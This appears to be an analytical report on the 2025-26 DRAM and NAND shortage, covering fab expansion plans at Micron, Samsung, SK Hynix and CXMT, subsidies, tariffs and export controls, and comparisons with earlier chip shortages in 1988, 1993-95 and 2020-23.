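These measures have worked better than Micron expected. In December 2025 the company forecast that the industry would ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026, and by September it had raised its forecast to around 25%. At 2025 capacity, five percentage points equal roughly 110,000 wafers a month, more than five times the capacity of the first installation at Yongin. Fabs that makers announced after prices began rising sharply have not contributed to this increase.

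### Micron's $200 billion plan

In June 2025 Micron announced that it would invest about $200 billion in the United States, roughly $150 billion in manufacturing and $50 billion in research, according to I-Connect007's *Micron, Trump Administration Announce Expanded U.S. Investments in Leading-Edge DRAM Manufacturing*. Micron's *U.S. expansion* page lists two fabs in Boise, Idaho, and up to four in Clay, New York, as part of the plan. Micron also plans to expand a plant in Virginia and package HBM in the United States.

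Much of the manufacturing in Micron's $200 billion investment was already in the company's plans, although the US government presented the investment as its own success in the Department of Commerce's *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing*. Micron had previously described a possible $125 billion of investment over more than 20 years. The June announcement added $30 billion for the second Idaho fab, Virginia and HBM packaging, and the $50 billion for research was announced at the same time.

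On 9 July 2026, Micron raised its planned spending from $200 billion to more than $250 billion through 2035. If the earlier plan covered two decades, as Micron's New York and Idaho plans did, it averaged $10 billion a year. Spending $250 billion over ten years would average $25 billion a year, and the shorter schedule would account for more of that increase than the larger total.

It is unclear whether Micron's $250 billion U.S. investment plan includes the $3 billion for American suppliers. Reuters' *Micron boosts U.S. investment plan again, commits $250 billion through 2035* (2026) includes it in the total, but a company spokesperson told Manufacturing Dive that it is separate. In August, Micron also announced that it would spend $10 billion over ten years on a research lab in Boise (Dina, 2026, *Micron is spending $10bn on a memory research lab*). The lab's research may eventually lead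 to denser chips, but it does not increase current wafer output.

The dates for Idaho have moved forward since September 2025, while New York remains far off.

| Micron fab | Earlier date for first output | Date given in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 1 | Second half of 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho 2 | Capacity "beyond 2028" | End of 2028 |
| New York 1 | 2029, in a July 2026 report | 2030 |
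| Tongluo, Taiwan | Second half of 2027 | Mid-2027, for product shipments |
| Japan, DRAM expansion | | End of 2028 |
| Singapore, new NAND fab | | Second half of 2028 |

Micron's New York megafab is due to start producing DRAM in 2029, according to 박 (2026) in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*. Micron's expansion in Japan will probably add less memory than its size suggests, because the company intends it to support the move to newer processes, which take up more room.

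Even Idaho 1 comes too late for many orders. In its December 2025 earnings call, Micron said that in the medium term it could meet only about half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers (MarketBeat, 2025). The statement covered only some customers, who may have asked for more than they needed, so it doesn't mean the whole market was short by a third or more.

Micron has since obtained better evidence of demand. By September 2026 it had signed 26 long-term agreements that require customers to pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take it. Customers had backed these agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. They had committed to buy more than three-quarters of Micron's 2027 output, and most negotiations were already about 2028.

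### Samsung's and SK Hynix's projects

Makers seldom publish the wafer capacity of a new fab, so the table mostly gives the kind of output the companies plan.

| Project | Opening date, and when it was given | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | 2028 (November 2025) | HBM and other memory |
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | November 2025 (April 2024); cleanroom opened in October 2025 | Mainly DRAM for HBM |
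| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | May 2027 (July 2024); February 2027 for the first cleanroom (June 2026) | About 20,000 DRAM wafers a month at first, reportedly |
| SK Hynix Y2, Yongin | Spending approved through 2031 (August 2026) | Memory for AI |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | Spending approved through 2031 (August 2026) | Memory for AI |
| SK Hynix P&T7, Cheongju | End of 2027 (January 2026) | Packaging only, no new wafers |

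Samsung's P5 factory is the clearest example of a damaging delay. The company began preparing the site in 2023, stopped work in early 2024 and decided to resume only in November 2025. Without that break of nearly two years, P5 might have opened in 2026.

SK Hynix has announced the largest sums. On 29 June 2026 it said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three South Korean sites over the coming decades and finish the Yongin site 12 years sooner than planned. It warned that even this wouldn't meet the demand it expected (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Of the total, 600 trillion won is for Yongin and 100 trillion is for Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*).

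The board's decisions are a better measure of what SK Hynix will build than the headline figure. In August the board approved 54.3 trillion won, about 5% of that figure. Of this, 35.2 trillion is for Y2 and 19.1 trillion for M17, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). In July the board had approved 7.09 trillion won to speed up P&T7 without raising that plant's total budget of 19 trillion, according to Wang's *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion* (2026).

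### Why a maker might wait

Memory makers have good reason to fear building too much. Qimonda of Germany filed for insolvency in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, after the industry's expansion had led to a glut. Micron later bought Elpida. The remaining companies lost billions again in 2023.

A maker may also earn more by waiting to build, even if no glut follows. When buyers hardly cut their purchases as prices rise, a little extra supply lowers the price a lot. Suppose the elasticity of demand is −0.3 and Samsung, with 39% of the market, makes 10% more DRAM. World output rises by about 4% and the price falls by 12%, so Samsung's revenue falls by 3%, even before subtracting the cost of the fab.

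If Micron, with 23% of the market, raises output by 10%, the price falls by only 7% and Micron's revenue rises by 2%. More of the loss from the lower price falls on its rivals. Extra output raises a maker's revenue only if the price elasticity of demand, ignoring the minus sign, is larger than the maker's market share. So Samsung has the strongest reason to wait, even without any agreement with its competitors.

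The calculation changes over the years it takes to build a fab, because buyers have time to redesign their products or find new uses for cheaper memory. At a price elasticity of demand of −1, Samsung's 10% expansion would raise its revenue by about 6%. A maker that waits also risks losing customers to rivals that expand sooner, including CXMT of China.

Long-term agreements make building factories less risky. Micron expects its 26 agreements to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. About three-quarters of that revenue is subject to set pricing rules, mostly with both a floor and a ceiling, although Micron hasn't disclosed the floor prices.

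### Whether they are building as fast as they can

Micron attributes the shortage to demand growing faster than the industry can add cleanrooms. It said in September that it couldn't see when supply would catch up, even counting the space that all the makers planned to build. But in October its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said the imbalance might last another two years, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets*.

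Micron's spending supports this explanation. In December 2025 Micron planned to invest about $20 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in early September. By March it had raised that figure to more than $25 billion and planned to increase spending by more than $10 billion the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). The company now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone and more in the second. That puts the year's total above $50 billion, at least $15 billion more than the March figures implied.

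But profits have grown much faster than investment. Micron generated $89.7 billion of cash from operations in fiscal 2026 and had $62.3 billion left after investment, according to Ifeng's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). Micron invested about 31% of its cash flow, compared with nearly 80% the year before. SK Hynix plans to spend 54.3 trillion won on Y2 and M17 by 2031, which is less than its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026.

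Memory makers clearly have enough money to expand faster, but they may already be building as fast as they can. An extra $10 billion can't speed up construction or produce more lithography machines by next spring. Micron plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders, which could mean either that it has no more fabs it can build quickly or that it doesn't want to build more.

Most of Micron's spending increase in fiscal 2027 will go into construction, even though the buildings won't be ready before 2028. A maker trying to keep memory scarce would be unlikely to build years in advance. The makers did hold back earlier, when Samsung paused work at P5 and spending was low in 2023 and 2024, but that was before prices surged. A lack of cleanrooms now limits supply.

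The chipmakers can still change their plans, because a building accounts for only about a quarter of the cost of a working fab. For M15X, SK Hynix budgeted 5.3 trillion won for construction out of a total of more than 20 trillion. In October its finance chief said the company would build the frames of its new fabs, including Yongin and M17, earlier than planned but open the cleanrooms in stages, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. This lets SK Hynix expand quickly if demand holds up and leave floors empty if it doesn't. Equipment orders in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of the chipmakers' intentions than the number of buildings under construction.

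### Subsidies and tariffs

The US government finalized a grant of more than $6.1 billion to Micron in December 2024, according to *Statement from Vice President Kamala Harris* (Harris, 2024). The grant comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and supports one fab in Idaho and two in New York. Micron planned to spend $50 billion on domestic manufacturing through 2030, so the grant covers about 12% of that.

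A federal tax credit is probably worth more to Micron than the grant. Since 2026 it has returned 35% of qualifying investment in American chip factories, up from 25%. If all of the $50 billion qualified, the credit would come to $17.5 billion, almost three times the grant. A company must begin construction by the end of 2026 to get the credit, which gives Micron a reason to start buildings early regardless of where it expects memory prices to go.

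The grant also seems to have kept Micron from spending some of its cash on share buybacks. The company plans to increase buybacks from 9 December 2026, exactly two years after it signed the grant agreement.

The subsidies will do more to change where Micron builds than to relieve the current shortage. NIST's *Micron (New York)* page projects that the US share of advanced memory manufacturing will rise from less than 2% to about 10% by 2035. Micron aims to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. Since it has 23% of the world market, that would be about 9% of the total, which is consistent with NIST's projection.

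Other governments are also subsidizing chipmakers. South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 15% to 20% in 2025, and Japan has offered Micron up to ¥500 billion for its expansion in Hiroshima.

Tariffs are a much blunter way to attract factories. When Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that memory makers could either pay a 100% tariff or build in America. Such a tariff would hurt American buyers long before new domestic factories could supply them, because they have almost no other domestic supply and sellers with plenty of other customers would have little reason to absorb the cost. A tariff on chips alone would also miss the memory inside imported phones and servers, which would favor companies that assemble their products abroad.

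US export controls limit how much Samsung and SK Hynix can expand in China. SK Hynix makes a large part of its DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung makes much of its NAND in Xi'an. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew their standing permission to bring in American chipmaking tools, effective at the end of the year. It said it would grant licenses to keep the plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them. That rules out some of the quickest ways to add capacity and leaves the two companies more dependent on new buildings in South Korea.

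## Chinese memory makers

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, probably added more wafer capacity in 2026 than Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. The shortage would have been worse without that capacity, but CXMT is unlikely to end the shortage early. Forecasters already include its new factories in their estimates, and a large part of the added capacity may go to HBM for Chinese accelerators. Chinese supply could lower prices sooner in NAND flash, where YMTC passed Japan's Kioxia in 2026 to become the third-largest maker by shipments.

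### What the two companies make

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) began in 2016 as a project of the Hefei city government and the chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces much of CXMT's early technology to Qimonda, a failed German memory maker. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents and hired some of its engineers. Hefei's state investors paid for 80% of the project's first phase and kept funding the company until it made its first annual profit in 2025. Even then, its accumulated losses stood at about 36.65 billion yuan, or roughly $5 billion.

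Low-power DRAM, the kind in phones, brought in about 66% of CXMT's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). Most of the rest came from DDR memory for PCs and servers. In the second quarter, CXMT earned more from servers than from phones for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026).

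Most of CXMT's 2026 output uses a process called G4, which is roughly equal to the generation before Micron's 1-alpha and three generations behind 1-gamma. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity at the end of 2027 but to ship only 12% of the bits that year, which implies about 30% fewer bits per wafer than the world average. They estimate that DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more per bit than it costs the three leaders.

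CXMT is much closer to the leaders in the products it can offer. Reuters reported in August that CXMT was already mass-producing LPDDR6, the newest standard for phone memory, for a Xiaomi folding phone, while SK Hynix planned its first shipments for the second half of the year. The standard governs how a chip exchanges data, while the manufacturing process determines how many chips fit on a wafer. CXMT hasn't disclosed how many LPDDR6 chips it makes or what share of them work.

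YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), based in Wuhan, makes 267-layer NAND flash, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026). SK Hynix began producing 321-layer NAND in late 2024. Layer counts are only a rough guide, but YMTC seems to trail by less than CXMT does. YMTC had 14% of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 황's *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (2026).

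### How much of the growth was price

CXMT's revenue doubled from $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.6 billion in the second. TrendForce estimated that phone DRAM prices rose by at least 70–83% in the second quarter, depending on the type, and had forecast a rise of 58–63% for conventional DRAM as a whole. If phone DRAM made up two-thirds of CXMT's sales, the company's average price rose by about 70%. That would have raised revenue to about $12.5 billion, accounting for about 70% of the increase. CXMT would also have had to sell about 17% more bits to reach $14.6 billion.

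A calculation from CXMT's accounts gives almost the same result. Revenue was 50.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026), and 99.5 billion in the second. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 79% to 87.6%. Production costs therefore also rose 17%, from about 10.6 billion yuan to 12.3 billion. If the cost per bit stayed the same, CXMT sold about 17% more bits, and higher prices explain the rest of the revenue growth. If each bit got cheaper to make, CXMT sold somewhat more than that, and price explains a little less.

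The third-quarter revenue and margin in the table come from *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Counterpoint's market-share figures for the first two quarters come from fnnews (2026).

| 2026 | Revenue | Share, TrendForce | Share, Counterpoint | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 50.8 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) | 7.6% | 8% | about 79% |
| Q2 | 99.5 billion yuan ($14.6 billion) | 9.5% | 10% | 87.6% |
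| Q3 | 118.7 billion yuan (about $17.6 billion) | | 9% | 89.5% |

CXMT's revenue grew by 19% in the third quarter, while the whole DRAM market grew by 24.5%. Its production costs hardly changed, so most of its growth probably came from higher prices again, although the company credited higher volumes and lower unit costs as well. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under more pressure in the fourth quarter as rivals ship expensive HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). CXMT can therefore lose revenue share even while its share of the world's DRAM bits grows.

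Higher prices also accounted for most of YMTC's revenue growth. Its parent company, CCSH, took in 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, three times its quarterly average for 2025. YMTC's average NAND price was 2.7 times the 2025 average, which implies that it sold only about 9% more bits than in an average 2025 quarter.

### Share listings and new factories

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July and raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). The shares closed 466% above the offer price on the first day, valuing the company at about $487 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026). Fewer than 7% of the shares were tradable, so that price reflects the views of a small part of the market.

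In its prospectus, CXMT assigned 20.5 billion yuan to better production lines and processes and 9 billion to research. In September, it announced another 35 billion yuan for wafer testing and product development, much of it from the extra money the listing had raised, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026). CXMT had earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than it raised from investors, so money is no longer its main constraint.

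YMTC's parent, CCSH, has applied to raise 33 billion yuan in a Shanghai IPO. It plans to spend 20.8 billion on upgrading YMTC's production lines, which were already running near full capacity, and 12.2 billion on research. The exchange accepted the application on 21 August, but this only started the review (Nordqvist, 2026, *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*).

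In August CXMT had three fabs, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, which together could process roughly 300,000 wafers a month. It is building more in Shanghai and Hefei and has discussed a second Beijing fab with local officials. Together these projects could raise its capacity above 600,000 wafers a month, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (2026). The table gives estimates by Wang and colleagues, in thousands of wafers a month.

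| Maker | Capacity, end of 2026 | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 15 | 50 | 110 |
| SK Hynix | 595 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Micron | 385 | 30 | 90 | 115 |
| CXMT | 350 | 85 | 70 | 80 |

By these estimates, CXMT accounts for 45% of the wafer capacity that the four companies added in 2026. But its wafers produce fewer bits than average, so the 85,000 it added produce about as many bits as 60,000 average wafers, no more than SK Hynix added.

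Some forecasts go much further. The research firm Citrini expects CXMT to reach 950,000 wafers a month by 2030, and the investor Dan Niles thinks China could have 30% of the DRAM market by then. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be at 500,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. To reach Citrini's figure, it would then have to raise its monthly output by 225,000 wafers each year, almost three times its expected pace in 2028.

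### Export controls

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license to supply chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that make DRAM at 18 nanometers or finer, or NAND with 128 layers or more. CXMT and YMTC both make chips this advanced despite the rules. YMTC has also been on the Entity List since December 2022, so suppliers need a US license to sell it American technology.

Neither CXMT nor YMTC can buy extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML. With older machines, CXMT has to print the finest patterns in several passes, and each pass takes time and can introduce defects. CXMT's next process, G5, should still be possible, because Micron made its roughly equivalent 1-alpha generation this way. Wang and colleagues expect G5 to be difficult, with lower yields at first. YMTC is less affected because NAND doesn't need such fine patterns.

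Analysts disagree about how much this will hold CXMT back. The bank Nomura expects CXMT's share of world DRAM output to rise from about 10% to 18% by the end of 2028. Morningstar valued the shares at less than a third of their first-day closing price because it thinks CXMT will struggle to shrink its chips further without extreme ultraviolet light. In Nomura's pessimistic case, governments cut off CXMT's supply of equipment and materials, which lowers its profit in 2027 and 2028 by about a third.

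Even older lithography machines are hard to get in large numbers, since ASML can build only a limited number and other memory makers want them too. Chinese toolmakers are developing replacements but probably can't produce many soon. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten export controls. If CXMT couldn't get the machines for its Shanghai factory as a result, finishing the building quickly would not increase the memory supply.

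### CXMT's move into HBM

US rules have barred the three leading makers from selling modern HBM to China since December 2024, so Chinese companies that design AI accelerators, such as Huawei and Cambricon, need a domestic supplier. Making HBM is a poor use of CXMT's wafers in the short run, because conventional DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer and a higher margin. CXMT's prospectus includes no HBM project.

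Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to push CXMT's HBM capacity from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT's total capacity would grow by 235,000 wafers a month over those three years. HBM would take 95,000 of that, or 40%, leaving 140,000 for the memory in phones, PCs and ordinary servers. These figures depend on a guess about Chinese policy, and CXMT might move more slowly while ordinary DRAM is so profitable.

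Low yields make the trade-off worse. Wang and colleagues estimated in June that only about 25% of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 was usable after wafer production and stacking. By December CXMT was making small amounts of the newer HBM3E, with yields of 20–30% against roughly 70% at SK Hynix, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). At a 25% yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers to make the same number of working stacks as it would at 70%, even if the chips are the same size.

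### Foreign phone and PC makers

Acer and ASUS have begun using CXMT's memory, and Apple, Dell and HP have reportedly qualified it for devices they sell in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Qualifying a chip means testing and approving it, which doesn't commit a company to buying it. Supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES that CXMT's output was booked through 2027, with Dell, HP, Lenovo and Apple ahead of smaller buyers. This suggests that those four companies have placed orders, but CXMT declined to discuss Apple, according to iTiger's *CXMT Highlights Smartphone, AI Advances as Market Share Climbs*.

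The main risk to these buyers is political. The Pentagon lists CXMT as a company with links to China's military, and CXMT sued in a Washington federal court on 28 August to get off the list. ChinaTechNews.com's *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) cites a Chinese compliance lawyer who noted that judges had recently been willing to scrutinize the government's evidence in similar cases. Even if CXMT wins, a separate law passed in 2022 will bar US federal agencies from buying electronics with chips made by CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, starting in December 2027. HP and Dell sell many computers to the government, so they have a strong reason to keep Chinese memory out of their American models.

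Congress could go further. In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for banning CXMT from the American market (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). Apple has faced similar pressure before. In 2022 it reportedly planned to use YMTC's flash in some iPhones, then dropped the idea after objections in Washington and new export rules.

A brand that relied on CXMT and lost access would have to find another supplier when the other makers have promised most of their output to other customers. Using Chinese chips only in devices sold in China limits that risk and saves the brand's Samsung or Micron chips for products it sells elsewhere.

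### Whether they can end the shortage early

CXMT has so far kept its prices close to those of the three leading makers, despite hopes that Chinese makers will flood the market with cheap memory. Its average DRAM price in the first quarter of 2026 was only about 5–10% below theirs, and Wang and colleagues expect the gap to widen mainly because the leaders sell more server memory. TrendForce expected CXMT to push for larger price increases on phone DRAM than Samsung in the third quarter, to catch up. Retail DDR5 kits with CXMT chips cost about as much as other kits.

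CXMT also sells mostly to Chinese customers. It has signed a five-year server DRAM agreement worth more than $7 billion with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a $3 billion deal with Tencent. Alibaba, another large customer, owns almost 4% of the company. CXMT said in its prospectus that it couldn't yet make enough to meet Chinese demand, according to *Chinese chipmaker CXMT set to list in Shanghai* (Chen, 2026).

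CXMT still helps buyers outside China by adding to the world's supply of memory. If ByteDance buys a server module from CXMT, it doesn't have to outbid an American company for one from Samsung. China uses about 30% of the world's memory, so CXMT could triple its output and still sell all of it at home. The rest of the world would benefit almost as much as if CXMT exported the chips.

CXMT probably can't add enough supply to end the shortage. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027, even after counting every maker's new capacity. If the gap is 12% and CXMT makes 12% of the world's bits, it would have to more than double its output that year to close it. TrendForce estimates a much smaller shortfall for 2026, 1–2%, which could close if CXMT did a little better than expected. But CXMT's largest new plant, in Shanghai, is only due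 to start volume production in 2027 and will take time to fill.

CXMT is more likely to affect how far prices fall after the shortage. With a gross margin of almost 90%, it could cut its prices by three-quarters and still cover its production costs, so it has good reason to keep building after prices start to fall. Its state investors have also shown they will fund it through years of losses. If its Shanghai plant reaches full capacity in 2028, when TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to decline, the extra chips would make prices fall faster.

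That could happen earlier in NAND, where TrendForce already expects a surplus in 2027. YMTC is moving from consumer products to data center drives, but Chinese cloud providers have cut their 2027 orders for these drives. If YMTC keeps raising its output anyway, it will have to win customers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Kioxia, most obviously by charging less.

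## The pandemic chip shortage and the 1990s memory boom compared

The 2026 shortage looks most like the one in 1988, when memory makers had cut back after a slump and were moving their production lines to a new kind of chip just as computers began to need more memory. The mid-1990s boom is more useful as a warning, because it ended with prices collapsing in less than a year even though demand kept growing. The pandemic shortage, which most people remember best, mainly involved chips other than memory, which were cheap and earned their makers little.

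### The pandemic shortage, 2020–23

When the pandemic began, carmakers expected sales to collapse and canceled many of their chip orders. Meanwhile, people at home were buying laptops and game consoles, and PC sales in the last quarter of 2020 were 26% higher than a year earlier. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait behind those companies for chips. Carmakers were also less important customers, because chipmakers earned far more from smartphones than from vehicles, as S&P Global noted in January 2022.

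Carmakers were mostly short of microcontrollers and power chips, simple parts made on old production lines whose owners had paid off the machines long ago. Nobody could build a new line and sell such chips at the old price, so supply grew slowly. The shortage worsened in early 2021, when a winter storm shut three chip plants in Austin, Texas, in February and a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Japan in March. Renesas supplied about 30% of the world's car microcontrollers.

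The chip shortage kept carmakers from building more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, or about a tenth of a normal year's sales, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023). They lost 3.5 million of those vehicles in the third quarter. Carmakers lost another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. S&P Global Mobility compared carmakers' announcements with its estimates of what they had planned to build, so the totals are uncertain. A rival firm, AutoForecast Solutions, counted more than 10.5 million lost vehicles in 2021 and nearly 4.4 million in 2022, according to Emkay's *Microchip Shortage* (2023).

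In 2022, electronics companies' stockpiles led to a glut of memory chips, but carmakers were still short of microcontrollers. The glut didn't ease that shortage because memory factories can't easily switch to making microcontrollers.

### The shortage of 1988

The 1988 shortage followed a glut. The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip fell from $8.95 in January 1985 to $2.95 that September, according to Tedium (2016). American makers accused Japanese companies of selling below cost, and most of the American companies left the business. A 1986 U.S.-Japan trade agreement discouraged such sales, and Japanese makers cut their output. In autumn 1987, many makers began retooling plants for a new one-megabit chip, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

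BGR's *The '80s Had A RAM And Oil Crisis Too* reports that by the summer of 1988, the price of a megabyte of memory had risen from about $199 to $505, and the price of a 256-kilobit chip from $2.95 to $12.45. BGR says the chip's price rose "in a matter of weeks," but if Tedium dates the $2.95 price correctly, the rise took almost three years. The $12.45 price was only 39% above the January 1985 price, so most of the increase reversed the earlier crash.

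Makers hesitated to build new factories for demand that might not last, according to Tech Monitor, a trade publication. In September 1988, Intel's chairman, Gordon Moore, predicted that the shortage would last into 1989, perhaps until the third quarter. Some analysts expected it to ease within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Chairman Expects Chip Shortage to Continue* (1988). Memory still cost $505 a megabyte until June 1989, and then its price fell steeply, according to Motherboard's *The year that the entire computer industry ran out of memory*, so Moore's forecast was closer.

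The one-megabit chips that had worsened the shortage also helped end it. *News, Notes & Quotes* (1988), in START, a magazine for Atari owners, reported a forecast that makers would produce about 35 million of them a month by December 1988. At the time of the article, makers were producing 66 million 256-kilobit chips a month. Since each one-megabit chip held four times as much, the forecast output would supply about twice as many bits. The move to HBM can't end the 2026 shortage this way, because HBM yields fewer bits per wafer.

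### The boom of 1993–95

On 4 July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made about 60% of the world's supply of the epoxy resin used to encase chips. Distributors were soon asking $65–72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 early the week before, according to Tech Monitor. Tech Monitor attributed the increase to panic, since other resin makers had plenty of unused capacity and chipmakers had resin in stock. Sumitomo restarted production before the end of the year, and the American chip industry's trade association said this would avert the feared shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

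PCs were the main cause of the boom, which lasted until late 1995. The fire explains only a jump in spot prices. Sales of home PCs in the United States grew by 42% in 1994 and 22% in 1995, according to Dataquest's *Semiconductor Supply and Pricing Worldwide 1996* (1996), a collection of the research firm's reports to its clients. The industry also expected Windows 95, Microsoft's new operating system, to make people buy more memory. World DRAM revenue rose by 81.5% in 1995.

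Memory prices hardly rose over the 1990s boom as a whole. Chuma and Hashimoto found in *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (2008) that the average price per bit was almost constant from 1991 to 1995. Some buyers did pay more in March 1995, when the price of a standard 4-megabit chip was as much as 60% above existing contract prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995).

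But even flat prices were very good for the makers, because DRAM usually got 25–30% cheaper every year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop*. Four years at that rate would have cut the price by 68–76%, so by 1995 buyers were paying roughly three to four times what they would have paid if the usual decline had continued. Micron's gross margin on memory reached 65% that year, according to its annual report for fiscal 1996, *Form 10-K/A*.

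Memory makers used their profits to build and expand plants. Texas Instruments was expanding two plants and building another, Micron planned to spend $1.3 billion on a fourth plant, and Samsung had a new factory almost ready. Chipmakers' spending on equipment rose 76.6% in 1995, according to Semiconductor Digest.

### The crash of 1996

Spot prices began to weaken in Taiwan in October 1995, and the decline spread to Europe, Japan and finally North America. Within about three months it had reached contract prices, which fell by an average of 30% between the last quarter of 1995 and the first quarter of 1996. The table shows prices for a 16-megabit chip, taken from Dataquest, The Christian Science Monitor and Tech Monitor.

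| Date | Price of a 16-megabit DRAM chip |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1995 | $53.50, contract |
| March 1996 | Below $30, spot |
| Summer 1996 | $7, wholesale |
| October 1996 | $12–14, wholesale |
| Early 1997 | Below $6, against a production cost of $7–8 |

The price of Micron's main product, a 4-megabit chip, fell 78% between December 1995 and August 1996. The company shipped 77% more megabits in fiscal 1996 than the year before, but its memory revenue fell 3%. By the last quarter, it was earning a better margin on the PCs it assembled than on its chips.

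Dataquest still expected PC shipments to grow in 1996, but only by a single-digit percentage, while its forecasts for the main types of DRAM chip imply that makers would produce 58% more bits. Factories were getting many more working 16-megabit chips from each wafer, and buyers were using up stocks left over from 1995. Windows 95 increased demand for memory, but the extra supply had arrived six months earlier.

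Forecasters were slow to see how bad the 1996 slump would be. In October 1995, Dataquest predicted that sales of all chips would grow by 22% in 1996. In April 1996 it lowered its forecast to the low teens and rejected the idea of a repeat of the 1985 slump. Chip sales fell by 7% that year, and DRAM revenue by nearly 40%, according to *DRAM market down* (2002).

Spot prices fell in November 2026. If contract prices followed as quickly as they did in 1996, they would start to fall in early 2027. But spot prices also fell in March 2026 and no crash followed, so the November drop is only weak evidence that one is coming.

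### How the shortages compare

| | 1988 | 1993–95 | 2020–23 | Since late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Output cuts, retooling and growing demand for computers | Growing demand for PCs | Canceled orders and demand for home electronics | Demand from data centers after years of low investment |
| Chips affected | Mainly 256-kilobit DRAM | 4- and 16-megabit DRAM | Mostly cheap chips from old lines | DRAM and NAND |
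| Sellers | Japanese makers had over 70% of DRAM sales | Top three had 36.5% of DRAM sales | Many, but few for some car chips | Top three have 87% of DRAM sales |
| Buyers | Many computer and game companies | Many PC makers | Carmakers and many other industries | A few cloud providers buy a large share |
| Price change | 256-kilobit chip up about fourfold from its 1985 low | Roughly flat instead of falling 25–30% a year | No single measure; waiting times lengthened | Conventional DRAM contracts up 5.5–6.6 times by the end of 2026 (forecast) |
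| Length | Autumn 1987 to mid-1989 | Over two years | Late 2020 to mid-2023 for carmakers | More than a year so far |
| What ended it | More one-megabit chips | New supply, slower PC growth and large stocks | Weaker demand for electronics; slow recovery in car chips | Not over |

### Whether the cycle has ended

Some analysts think the memory business has changed permanently. TechInsights reported that forecasters increasingly expected makers' long-term operating margins to settle above the averages of earlier cycles. It estimated the three leaders' combined operating income from DRAM at about $1.7 trillion for 2026 to 2028. Willy Shih of Harvard disagreed, telling Roytburg that this was the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude." The earlier cases mostly support Shih, although they are little help in predicting when prices will fall.

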